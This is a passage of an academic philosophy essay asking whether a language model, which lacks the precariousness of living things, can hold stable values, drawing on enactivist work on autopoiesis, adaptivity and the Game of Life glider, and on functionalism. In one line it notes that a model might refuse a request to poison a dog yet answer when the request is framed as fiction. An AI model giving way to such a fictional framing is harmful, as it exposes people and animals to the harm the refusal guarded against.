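# Can an agent without vulnerability hold stable values? Enactivist and functionalist answers

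## The question and the ideas it rests on

Enactivism and functionalism are theories in the philosophy of mind that differ on what it takes to have values. Enactivists hold that mind arises from the activity by which a living being maintains itself and deals with its surroundings. They think things matter only to a being that has to keep itself going and can fail at it. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what brings it about and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. This definition doesn't depend on what something is made of or whether it is alive, so a functionalist can credit a machine with values even if the machine has nothing to lose. The dispute is older than today's AI systems, but it now has practical importance because developers train those systems to act as if they cared about honesty and avoiding harm, and want that behaviour to last.

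### A bacterium and a refusal

The bacterium *E. coli* swims using thin filaments called flagella, and now and then it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Chemotaxis*, it tumbles less when it is moving towards the source of a chemical that attracts it. This keeps it on course, which is enough to bring it to a source of sugar.

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A user might ask one how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the model might decline and suggest talking to the neighbour.

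Enactivists find a value in the first case and none in the second. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare ChatGPT with a bacterium on a sugar gradient. The cell's metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them. This self-production determines which chemicals are good or bad for the cell, and the cell swims accordingly. ChatGPT, by contrast, depends on people and hardware to keep it in existence, its standard of success is an error measure outside its own operation, and it does nothing until prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that the last point weakens once engineers give a model memory, tools and the means to plan, but the other two still apply. On this view, the model would have been no worse off if it had explained how to poison the dog.

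A functionalist, by contrast, tells a desire from a reflex partly by its links to other states. The bacterium has a sensor, a way of registering whether things are improving, and a tumbling rate that depends on the result, which together form a short loop with few such links. The refusal might come from a much richer arrangement that includes internal representations of what the user wants and of the likely harm, and a tendency to avoid harm that competes with a tendency to be helpful. Whether a given model contains such an arrangement has to be investigated. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation. A functionalist could easily rank the two cases in the opposite order from an enactivist.

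The enactive reading of the bacterium example depends on the swimming serving the cell's upkeep. The link between what a bacterium swims towards and what keeps it alive is closer in some species than in others. For decades biologists studied this behaviour as if it had nothing to do with whether the cell needed food. Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, cite evidence against that assumption: in some species, chemicals that resemble a nutrient but that the cell cannot metabolise do not attract it. *E. coli*, however, swims towards some compounds that it does not take up at all.

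### Enactivism, from the cell upwards

The starting point was the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, developed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system, such as a cell, continuously produces the parts and boundary that make it up, whereas a car factory produces something other than itself. In 1979 Varela extended the idea to other systems with a similar circular organisation, including the nervous and immune systems.

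The word "enaction" came later, in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Varela wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they used it to mean that an organism, through its activity and history, "brings forth" a world of things that are significant to it. The book contrasted this with the view of the mind as a computer that builds representations of a world that is already there, and it drew on phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience) and Buddhist thought. Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo have since done much to develop the idea into a theory. They came to think autopoiesis was not enough by itself, because a system could produce itself without doing anything about the conditions it meets. Enactivism has other branches, but the argument about values belongs mainly to this original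 one.

The enactivist answer relies mainly on two concepts. The first is operational closure, an organisation in which every process depends on other processes of the same system. Di Paolo and Thompson describe an investigator who looks for it by interfering with processes one at a time and watching which others stop. Whenever stopping A also stops B, she draws an arrow from A to B. A group of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds the catalysts together so that the reactions inside can run, and those reactions make the components that repair the membrane.

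A closed system can still depend on things outside it. A plant depends on sunlight, for example, but the sun is outside the loop because it does not depend on the plant. Closure is also not rare. Di Paolo and Thompson find trivial cases of it in cellular automata, simple grid simulations whose cells hold one another in equilibrium. They therefore add a second requirement, precariousness, meaning that the processes would run down without the activity of the whole.

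The other concept is sense-making, a term from a talk Varela gave in 1981. It means evaluating encounters by their consequences for the continuation of one's own identity. Sucrose is the usual example. A chemist can describe the molecule completely without mentioning food, and sucrose is food only because some organisms need it for their metabolism.

Enactivists disagree about how much to read into the word "evaluating". Some attribute concern, care and a point of view to all living things. Others insist that we need not think of a bacterium as *experiencing* the value of sugar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a trade-off. A thin notion of sense-making is credible for bacteria but explains little about minds like ours, while a thick one explains more but is harder to believe of bacteria. The trade-off also affects the comparison with AI. If sense-making is thin, showing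 that a language model lacks it doesn't show that the model lacks values in the ordinary sense.

Benthall (2026), in *Enactivism and the well-being of Artificial Intelligence*, places enactivism between functionalism and the view that minds need particular biological materials. An artificial system that built and maintained itself could qualify as having a mind. Benthall argues that language models do not qualify, because they are products of an industrial process and have no motive of their own for staying in existence.

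### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a desire because of the role it plays in the system that contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity may fill that role. Something quite different might fill it in a Martian or an android, which would then be in pain too. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisability.

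The role includes relations to other mental states, which separates functionalism from the older behaviourist idea that wanting coffee just *is* a tendency to order it. Someone who wants coffee will order it when it is available, unless a stronger desire prevents them. Applied to values, honesty would be whatever inner state inclines an agent to tell the truth, weighs against the temptation to lie, and shapes the agent's plans and judgements accordingly. Hilary Putnam and David Lewis developed the classic versions of functionalism, which differ on where the description of the role should come from. Some related views have even weaker requirements. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a narrow dispositionalism on which an agent's dispositions to act determine whether it has beliefs and desires.

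### How a language model gets its dispositions

Nobody writes the refusal into a language model as a rule. It comes out of training, which has several stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The model starts with random parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example, the model receives the opening words "Elephants don't play" and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). At first its predictions are nonsense, and "purple" may get the highest probability. The training program compares the predictions with the word that actually followed, "chess", measures the error, and works backwards through the network, adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with more text. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters,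 was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including instructions for poisoning a dog. Developers then fine-tune it on tasks paired with answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they approve of more likely. Much of the moral training happens at this stage. Developers can also use AI for part of this work. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and is trained on the revisions. A second model that has learned the principles then supplies the feedback. All this training produces a *trained disposition*, a tendency to choose or respond in certain ways. The term leaves open whether the tendency should be called a value.

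Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, even during conversations. The model can take account of what the user said earlier because that text is part of its input. Systems that keep notes between sessions likewise feed the notes back in as text. The disposition to refuse is therefore stored in weights that stay the same until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

### Three claims about agents without vulnerability

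Enactivist writing about AI contains at least three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The mildest claim is that without vulnerability an agent's values are not its own. It relies on a distinction between intrinsic norms, which arise from a system's own organisation, and derived norms, which its designers or users set. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, apply this distinction to language models. The models produce text with the structure of purposeful speech because they learned from people who had purposes, but they have no intrinsic norms to guide how they handle a conversation. Someone who accepts this claim can still say that a model has values in some borrowed sense.

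A stronger claim is that such an agent has no values at all. Di Paolo and Thompson come close to this claim when they count a system as cognitive only if the norm of its own continued existence and flourishing governs its behaviour. If a language model fails that test, it has no mind that could hold values. Cannon argues in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that what has value for an entity depends on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on the kind of being it is. If relevance also begins with self-maintenance, as enactivists hold, then nothing has value for a thing that does not maintain itself.

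The third claim is a prediction that whatever the agent has in place of values will not last. Heylighen (2026) makes a version of it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Heylighen argues that organisms have layers of inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. On this account, these mechanisms give biological values their persistence and force, while language models have only "acquired preferences" without such mechanisms to back them.

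Heylighen accepts the first claim and something like the third but rejects the second. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and by that definition a language model has some. He bases his remark about persistence on the contrast with organisms, but he also reports that the model's weights are frozen after training, which seems to make its preferences durable.

Having a value of one's own is different from keeping it. A thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees for thirty years without valuing warmth, and a convert can sincerely adopt a faith and lose it within months. So we can't predict how language models will behave next year from an argument that they have no values of their own. Nor would a decade of impeccable behavior by a model refute the enactivist account of what values are.

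### What "stable" can mean

The prediction that trained dispositions will not last is also vague until one says which kind of stability they are supposed to lack.

*Consistency* means holding the same value across situations. A shopkeeper is consistently honest if she gives correct change both to her regulars and to a tourist who can't tell the coins apart.

*Persistence* is holding a value over time, as when a man who gave up meat at twenty for the animals' sake still refuses it at sixty for the same reason.

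A value is *robust* if an agent keeps it after learning more or becoming more capable. A junior clerk may turn down bribes only because she doesn't know how to hide them. If she is promoted to run the office, learns how to hide them, and still turns them down, her honesty is robust.

Fixed weights give a language model a rather trivial kind of persistence, since the same file will carry the same dispositions for as long as someone keeps it and runs it in the same way. They do not guarantee consistency, because a model might refuse the question about the dog and then answer it when the user presents it as a scene from a novel. Robustness becomes relevant only when somebody changes the weights or gives the model new powers.

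Consistency also depends on how one describes the value. A bacterium that swims towards sugar when hungry and ignores it when full looks inconsistent if the value is "sugar", but consistent if the value is staying alive. The enactivist has a reason to prefer the second description, because that value comes from the cell's own organisation. When a language model refuses one request and grants a very similar one, an observer has to infer from its behaviour or its internals which value, if any, it was applying consistently.

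## What enactivists mean by vulnerability

By "vulnerability" enactivists mean the precariousness that they require in addition to closure, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of being breakable. A living cell is precarious because it has to keep doing work to hold its parts together. A rock can break too, but it doesn't have to do anything to remain a rock, because its atoms sit in a low-energy arrangement that takes work to pull apart.

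### The definition

*Extended Life* (Di Paolo, 2008) gives the usual definition of precariousness. An operationally closed system is in precarious circumstances if each of its processes, on its own, would tend to run down or stop under otherwise identical physical conditions.

The last condition, that the surroundings stay the same, is needed to show that the processes depend on one another. Suppose a biologist breaks open a bacterium in a dish of warm broth. The enzymes drift apart and the cell's reactions stop, even though the temperature and nutrients haven't changed, so the cell's organisation must have been keeping the reactions going. If she had frozen the dish instead, the reactions would also have stopped, but she would have learned nothing about whether they depended on one another.

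Di Paolo also distinguishes depending on a process from merely being influenced by it. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can bring each other into sync, but either would keep ticking if moved to another wall. The reactions in a cell can't continue outside it in this way.

Di Paolo's examples of closure without precariousness are self-sustaining patterns of activity in artificial neural networks and in Bittorio, a cellular automaton from *The Embodied Mind*. These patterns can be read as closed, but the rules that update them would work just as well if the patterns vanished.

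Di Paolo then argues that functionalism cannot capture precariousness, because precariousness is the impermanence of a system's material and not a positive property that could play a role. This is the least secure part of the account. Saying that a system "would run down on its own" describes causes and effects without mentioning carbon or water, so a functionalist could include it in the description of a role. Di Paolo's better point is that the form of the upkeep depends on the particular way the material decays. A description that leaves out the material may therefore leave out the decay that the upkeep counteracts.

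### Three fragilities in a glider

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish three types of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They illustrate all three with the glider, a moving pattern in the Game of Life.

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each tick, an "on" square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An "off" square turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. A glider consists of five "on" squares, and after four ticks the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal, although no square has moved. *Emergence Explained* suggests picturing the glider as fixed while the grid passes through it, much as matter passes through an animal's body.

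Randall Beer has studied the glider as a model of a living individual since 2004. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul set out its organisation in full. They define a process as one square coming on, going off or staying as it is, given the state of the squares around it. They count 352 processes, with 5,912 links from the result of one to the conditions for another. Thirty-two of the processes concern waste that the glider sheds as it moves, and nothing in the network depends on them. The other 320 form a closed network.

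Beer and Di Paolo distinguish the three types by separating what a system's definition already contains, which they call "hardwired", from what emerges from it. Only what emerges can disintegrate if it isn't maintained.

Systemic precariousness concerns the system as a whole. Beer and colleagues explain that a system is systemically precarious only if its identity emerges from an underlying substrate and can decay back into it. In the Game of Life, the grid and the rules are hardwired, so nothing that happens in the game can damage them. The glider is emergent, and it may break up into debris if it runs into stray "on" squares. Beer and colleagues considered every possible state of the 78 squares that hold a glider and its near surroundings. By their figures, only about one in 786 of the arrangements that contain a glider allow it to survive the next tick. Most of these arrangements are crowded,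 and on an empty grid a glider goes on forever. A video game character who disappears when her health points reach zero is not systemically precarious, because the programmer has specified that she exists and when she stops existing, and she has no smaller parts to fall apart into.

Processual fragility concerns the parts and seems closest to Di Paolo's earlier definition. The rule that three "on" neighbours switch a square on is hardwired, but other processes in the glider have to put those neighbours in the right place at the right time. One of the glider's five squares, placed alone on an empty part of the grid, goes off at the next tick.

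Even a pattern that looks inert can be fragile in this way. A block is a two-by-two arrangement of "on" squares that never changes. It lasts only because its four squares keep one another on at every tick. If a player switches one square off, its three neighbours turn it back on at the next tick, but if she switches two off, the other two go off as well. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that the block and the glider both meet the two conditions for autopoiesis.

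A cell is thermodynamically fragile because its proteins degrade and its chemical gradients leak away unless energy keeps flowing through it. The Game of Life contains no energy, and its rules apply at every tick without using anything up. The nearest thing to decay in the game is the rule that switches off a square with too few neighbours. A designer could make more of this fragility emergent rather than hardwired, for example by making every update use up a fuel that patterns had to collect, though existing gliders would not survive for long under that rule.

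### Dying, fearing and being switched off

Precariousness is different from mortality. A glider in Conway's Game of Life is precarious at every tick, even though it will never come to an end on an empty grid. An hourglass will certainly run out, but it isn't precarious, because its sand was never keeping itself going.

A precarious being does not have to feel vulnerable. In a person in dreamless sleep, the heart sends blood to the muscles that work the lungs, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. Each would fail without the other, but the sleeper feels none of this. Someone who is terrified of flying is no more precarious in the enactivist sense than the passenger dozing in the next seat.

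The risk of being switched off differs from precariousness because it depends on someone else's decision. Taping over a radio's switch removes the risk without changing how the radio keeps running. A bacterium has to feed even if nobody threatens it. A company's plan to retire a language model, or its promise never to do so, therefore has no bearing on whether the model is precarious.

A system can fail at its task without any effect on its existence. A chess program, for example, is in the same condition after losing a game as before it. But a starving bacterium that fails to find sugar comes closer to dying, and enactivists base their account of norms on this connection between failure and death.

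### From a candle to a server

A bacterium meets the definition easily. Nave (2022) points out in *Every body's gotta eat* that the bacterium's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and that the metabolism they make possible must constantly repair and replace them. If the supply of matter and energy stops, the structure itself falls apart.

A candle flame also meets this condition. Its heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning supplies more heat. Following the philosopher Mark Bickhard, *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* adds that the flame also creates an air current that brings in fresh oxygen and carries off waste. If someone blows the candle out, the wax, wick and oxygen remain, but nothing burns. Similarly, in a hurricane, warm, moist air rises and releases heat as its vapour condenses, which draws in more moist air from over the sea. *Enactivism and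 the Origins of Life* (2016) accepts this result and finds precariousness in hurricanes and even in sand dunes. The dune is a less convincing example, since it remains a heap of sand when the wind drops.

Enactivists who deny that a flame has a point of view have to say what else it lacks. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, all systems far from equilibrium tend to decay, but only living ones actively work against it. A flame draws in its own oxygen, though, so it isn't obvious that "actively" excludes it. Adaptivity distinguishes living systems from flames more clearly. It is a system's capacity to detect that it is nearing the limit of its viability (the range of conditions in which it can continue) and to act against this. A bacterium moving away from sugar tumbles and tries another direction, whereas a flame running out of wax burns lower and goes out. Di Paolo holds that sense-making requires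 both adaptivity and precariousness.

The glider doesn't do well on this point either, because it responds only to its own squares and the ones next to them, while squares further out also affect whether it survives. However, Beer and colleagues caution that an adaptive system doesn't have to sense the limit itself if it can sense an adequate proxy. The bacterium, for example, senses sugar rather than how close it is to dying.

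A thermostat is not precarious, although it forms a loop in which the temperature moves a switch, the switch controls a heater and the heater changes the temperature. The heater would keep heating if wired straight to the mains, and the switch would keep responding to temperature in a room with no heater. A thermostat left unplugged for a year will probably work when plugged in again.

The car is a harder case for the definition. In a running petrol engine, the engine turns the alternator, the alternator charges the battery, the battery supplies the spark, and the spark ignites the fuel that turns the engine. Each of these processes would eventually stop without the others. A running engine therefore seems to be a closed network of processes that would run down on their own, which is all the definition requires as worded.

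Nave answers cases of this kind by revising the definition. Her example is the control centre that keeps Britain's power grid at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success, since it would stop if it failed and the backup generators gave out. But its transistors and copper wires would stay intact, and it could carry on as before once the power returned. Nave argues that a cell depends on its activity to exist, whereas such a machine depends on it only to keep running. She concludes that closure among precarious processes is not enough. The structures that channel a system's energy, such as membranes and enzymes, must themselves need rebuilding by the activity they channel. By that standard, a stalled engine clearly belongs with the control centre rather than the cell. The flame seems to belong there too, since it doesn't make its own wick.

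A program on a maintained server fails Nave's test as well. Technicians replace the disks and a utility company supplies the power. When the program stops, its instructions stay in storage, and an operator can restore it or copy it to another machine. Two programs that each restart the other after a crash would be a harder case, because in the long run each would depend on the other, much like the parts of the running engine. But neither would do anything about a failing memory chip. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini draws the same contrast between organisms, which use energy from their environment to maintain themselves, and current autonomous systems, which pursue aims that others have assigned to them.

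### Does precariousness come in degrees?

Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis does not come in degrees, because a system either produces itself or doesn't, and Di Paolo agrees. Adaptivity does come in degrees, since one organism may cope with more threats than another. Precariousness is harder to classify because its definition seems to set a yes-or-no condition, that processes would "tend to" run down, but they may do so in a second or in a century.

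Some organisms survive as spores with almost no metabolism, and a spore that revives when conditions improve looks rather like Nave's control centre when the power comes back. But spores deteriorate while dormant. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) cites evidence that dormant yeast cells die as they gradually lose the ability to express their genes. A parked car also rusts, but it needs a mechanic to repair it. A yeast cell that revives in time can resume its own repairs, and this ability, rather than slow decay, distinguishes it from the car.

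One organism can also be closer to death than another without being more precarious. McShaffrey and colleagues describe states that a cell can survive for a while but that lead to its death unless something changes. A yeast cell with plenty of glucose but no other growth-supporting nutrients is in such a state. A well-fed yeast cell is in much less danger, yet its processes depend on one another just as much. *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators* (2018) offers ways to quantify this sort of danger for living things and for other structures that need a flow of energy.

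Di Paolo follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in suggesting another scale. Jonas thought that as organisms gained freedom over the history of life, they also became more precarious. An animal can look for food, but moving uses a lot of energy and exposes it to new risks. The water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from a bubble of air trapped in its hairs, can stay under for long periods, but it also risks losing the bubble. If that is right, precariousness varies with the number of things a way of life requires.

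The question of degree is also behind the enactivists' dispute with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. The theory begins with the observation that anything that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. In statistical terms, it avoids surprising ones. Friston argues that such a system will appear to maintain itself actively if it also has a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. He takes this to account for autopoiesis.

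Nave objects that a pendulum is stable in this way too. If self-maintenance is only stability, a pendulum and a person differ only in complexity. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path*, object to the assumption of a steady state. They hold that agents are precarious and have a history, during which even the variables and laws that describe them can change. A tadpole, for instance, does not become a frog by staying within the range of states normal for tadpoles. Di Paolo and colleagues concede that later versions of the principle might deal with this, and they don't claim to have proved otherwise.

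Nave's objection seems to me the stronger one as far as precariousness is concerned.

 

A pendulum hanging at rest is stable, but its existence does not depend on anything it does. Stability and precariousness are therefore different properties, even if the mathematics of the free energy principle can describe systems that have both.

### Precariousness inside a computer

Most computer models of cells depict precariousness without reproducing it. McShaffrey and colleagues found that modellers usually declare that the cell exists and then add conditions for its death, such as oxygen falling below some threshold. The researchers call this extrinsic viability. If the modeller deleted the oxygen condition, the simulated cell would carry on without oxygen.

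The glider is different because nobody wrote a rule for when it dies. Its limits follow from how its own processes depend on one another, which McShaffrey and colleagues call intrinsic viability. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* takes a similar approach to artificial agents. The designer supplies only low-level elements and rules, and an agent's body has to form from these and withstand disturbance. A glider's limits still depend partly on the observer. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone after any disruption to its organisation, and they note that its limits would shift if one allowed it to reassemble itself immediately afterwards.

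Di Paolo's older objection to Bittorio, that the update rules don't depend on the pattern, also applies to the glider, but only if the rules count as some of the system's own processes and not as the physics of its world. The laws of chemistry don't depend on the bacterium either, and nobody holds this against it. Beer treats the rules as physics, and on that reading the glider isn't a simulation of some other glider and really is fragile, both as a whole and in its parts.

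A glider in the Game of Life differs from a bacterium in how it gets its energy. When people play the game with counters on a board, the player supplies the energy by placing and removing every counter. On a computer, the electricity comes from the wall and keeps coming whether or not the glider survives. A bacterium has to obtain the energy for its own upkeep, and it stops getting energy if that upkeep fails. In a detailed simulation, a bacterium could therefore fall apart when its simulated upkeep fails, while the computer running the simulation keeps working.

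## The argument from self-maintenance to values

Enactivists start from a bacterium's need to keep itself going and derive values from it in four steps:

1. A precarious system has to act in order to continue.
2. Its organisation determines what helps it to continue and what harms it.
3. What helps and harms it therefore gives it norms of its own.
4. To be sensitive to those norms is to value things.

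The argument developed over about forty years, starting with the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). In 2002, Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela combined Jonas's ideas with the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, and concluded that organisms have purposes of their own. Di Paolo replied in 2005 that self-production could not support this conclusion without adaptivity. In 2007, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher used these ideas to define value in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, a report that became a book chapter in 2010.

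### Why a living thing has to act

Jonas began with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, an organism keeps its form while replacing its matter. This gives it a kind of freedom, since it doesn't depend on any particular molecules, but it must keep replacing them to stay alive. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

Thompson identifies three features of self-maintenance in *Living Ways of Sense Making*. An organism exists only through what it does. It has to keep doing this in surroundings that change and may be hostile. And because it has to renew itself, some events are favourable to it and others unfavourable.

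Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, doubt that any of this amounts to having a purpose. A candle flame also depends on some parts of its surroundings and not on others. It needs a gas that supports burning, such as oxygen, but not argon. Nobody concludes from this that the flame seeks or values oxygen.

Villalobos and Ward also argue that closure does not supply a purpose. When a bacterium swims, its movement changes what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves. This loop has no beginning or end, so an observer who describes the bacterium as aiming at sugar has treated one point on the loop as a target. Villalobos and Ward prefer the approach of Maturana, who described living things as closed systems without attributing purposes to them.

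Thompson accepts that an organism and its surroundings affect each other, but he holds that the organism adjusts this exchange in a way that its surroundings typically don't. A gliding bird, for example, tilts its wings to change how the wind moves it, but the wind doesn't adjust to the bird. A leaf in the same wind makes no such adjustment and is carried along.

The asymmetry shows which side is regulating, but a thermostat also regulates a room. The bird differs from the thermostat because its adjustments help to maintain the bird itself. Villalobos and Ward deliberately leave adaptivity out of their discussion, so their argument works best against enactivists who try to derive purposes from closure alone. Di Paolo had rejected that view ten years earlier.

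### What helps and what harms

Sugar helps a bacterium because of what the bacterium's metabolism does with it. To illustrate this, Di Paolo and colleagues imagine a mutation that reverses an organism's preferences, so that it pursues a poison. If genes alone determined what was good for the mutant, the poison would be good for it until it died, which they find absurd. A mutation could make the poison good only by turning the organism into one that thrived on it.

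They also describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug during a long illness. Eventually his metabolism changes so much that he survives doses that would kill most people, and he would die without the drug. The case shows that having a value is different from keeping it, because the drug's value comes from the patient's own organisation both before and after the change, yet the drug goes from being a poison to being a necessity.

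So far, though, "good" and "bad" only distinguish life from death, because self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a cell starts with 10 units of energy, loses 1 unit a minute and fails when its store reaches zero. Without food it fails at minute 10. If it gets a meal of 5 units at minute 6, its store rises from 4 to 9 and it fails at minute 15.

If a cell's only norm is to produce itself, it is doing equally well at minutes 1 and 9, since it is producing itself at both. By that norm, the meal makes no difference until minute 10, when the fed cell is alive and the unfed one is dead. The cell would therefore have no reason to look for food while it still had time to find some.

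Chemists have made vesicles that come close to meeting this condition. Thompson describes them as tiny bubbles that produce their own membrane and repair breaks in it. They have no internal metabolism, and they can't adjust to their surroundings as a bacterium does when it changes direction.

Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity. An adaptive cell registers that its store is falling and acts before it runs out. Conditions can then be better or worse for the cell by degrees. A meal of 5 units gives it five more minutes, and a meal of 1 unit gives it one. Strictly speaking, the time remaining gets shorter whether or not the cell registers it, but adaptivity lets differences in that time affect what the cell does.

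### Is survival enough to rank anything?

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett objects that norms of this kind only rule out states in which the organism cannot survive, and don't favour any of the states in which it can. Barrett finds the same limitation in *The Embodied Mind*, which argued that evolution keeps whatever is good enough to survive rather than finding the best solution.

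In Barrett's view, adaptivity does not remove the problem. An adaptive organism in trouble is trying only to restore its viability, so if it gains a new ability in the process, that is good luck. Enactivists can't easily add a goal beyond persistence, because they hold that an organism's norms come from its own organisation, and such a goal seems to come from somewhere else.

The cell with the energy store provides a partial answer. A store of 9 units is better for the cell than a store of 2, even though it is viable with either, because the larger store leaves nine minutes to find food instead of two. An enactivist can therefore rank viable states by how much disruption the organism could survive in each.

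But suppose the cell can live in either of two ponds, each of which always supplies exactly 1 unit a minute. The cell will survive equally well in both, so survival gives it no reason to prefer either. Many human preferences seem to make no difference to survival either, such as a pianist's preference for playing Schubert over Liszt.

Enactivists can reply that a person has self-sustaining processes besides metabolism, and that habits, for example, may have norms of their own. Barrett allows that this makes the theory much richer, but points out that each additional process would again value only its own persistence. The reply might explain why the pianist keeps returning to Schubert, but it is less help in explaining why a child likes playing the piano the first time she tries it, since she has no musical habit to preserve.

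Barrett suggests that enactivists may have to revise their basic idea of value as persistence. That seems right if they want the theory to cover enjoyment and creativity, but they can keep the idea unchanged if they only want to explain why food matters to a bacterium.

### Norms of the system's own

Weber and Varela took their idea of purpose from Kant. The parts of a watch serve the whole, but a watchmaker produced them. In an organism the parts produce one another, and Kant thought we can understand this only by treating the organism as if it had a purpose. He did not think this proved that the purpose was real. Weber and Varela went further and argued that an autopoietic system really is the purpose of its own activity, because its processes produce the system that they serve.

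In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave a more exact account of how self-maintenance could produce norms, focusing on biological function. On their organisational account, a part of a self-maintaining system has a function if it helps to maintain the system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the part, and the system contains different parts that contribute to this maintenance in different ways.

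A heart meets all three conditions. It helps keep the body going by pumping blood, the body keeps the heart going, and the body has distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. The heart's thumping noise does nothing for the body, so making it is not one of the heart's functions. A flame has no functional parts because it lacks such structures.

On the organisational account, a heart is supposed to pump because the body that sustains it depends on the pumping. The norm doesn't come from a designer, and we can identify it without knowing how hearts evolved. But nobody would say that a heart values pumping. The account therefore supports the claim that living systems have norms of their own, but leaves open whether they value anything.

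This account has trouble explaining failure. A heart that has stopped is no longer helping to maintain the body, so on a literal reading it no longer has the function of pumping and can't be failing to perform it. Barandiaran and Rama describe the general puzzle in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. Science explains what happens, and we don't say that a planet has moved incorrectly, but we do say that an organ is working badly or that an animal has made a mistake.

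### From "continues" to "ought to continue"

A critic can accept everything so far about how organisms work and still deny that any norm follows. A cell continues because its processes sustain one another, but that doesn't mean it *ought* to continue.

If "ought" means that anyone has a reason to help a self-maintaining system, the critic is clearly right. Some conditions are good for the bacterium that causes cholera, and doctors have good reason to prevent them. But enactivists don't need this kind of "ought". They claim that something can be good *for* a system, as water is good for a weed even when a gardener is about to pull it up.

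The critic can also ask why anything is good *for* the cell at all. A river needs rain to keep flowing, but a drought is bad for the people and fish that use the river, not for the river itself. The best reply is that a cell cannot escape the standard set by its own upkeep. A chess player can quit the game and no longer be subject to its rules, but a cell that permanently stops maintaining itself ceases to exist, so nothing is left that could follow a different standard.

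This reply makes the standard less arbitrary but doesn't quite make it a norm. At sea level, water has to stay below about 100 degrees Celsius to remain liquid, but it hasn't failed at anything when it boils. Something can depend on a condition for its existence without trying to meet that condition. To show that a system is trying, enactivists have to appeal to what it does when the condition is under threat. The claim that a cell has norms therefore relies on adaptivity as well as precariousness, although the four-step argument brings in sensitivity only at the end.

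Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, raise a different worry, that the norms might exist but have no effect. They borrow the example of a man, Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If the organisation of Sid's brain and body is enough to make him climb, his aim seems superfluous. The same goes for a cell whose chemistry is enough to make it swim.

Froese and colleagues therefore require that behaviour with an aim differ measurably from behaviour without one. They suggest looking for the difference in bursts of unpredictability in the body, though they acknowledge that this is speculative.

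Enactivists need not claim that a cell's norms are an extra force acting on it. A key is right for a lock because of their shapes, and being right doesn't itself help turn the key. Similarly, sugar is good for a cell because of what it does to the cell's processes. But this comparison makes enactivism harder to distinguish from functionalism. If the cell's norms consist in how its processes affect one another, then a full description of those effects also describes the norms, and a functionalist would readily agree.

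### The definition of value

Di Paolo and colleagues define the value of a situation as the extent to which it affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process that generates an identity. A process generates an identity when it makes the system a distinct individual. Their main example is metabolism. For the cell with 10 units of energy, one could measure the value of a 5-unit meal by the five minutes it adds.

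This definition is a proposal, and it goes further than the argument. If all four steps are sound, they show that precarious systems with adaptivity have values, but not that other systems lack them. The definition excludes those other systems by making precarious processes part of what value is. A functionalist could therefore accept every step of the argument about bacteria, reject the definition, and still attribute values to a machine that isn't precarious.

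The definition also applies to things the organism doesn't detect. Food that drifts past a cell undetected would still have been good for it. To value the food, the cell needs the sensitivity that adaptivity provides, and it can be sensitive to the wrong thing.

### How a bacterium can be wrong

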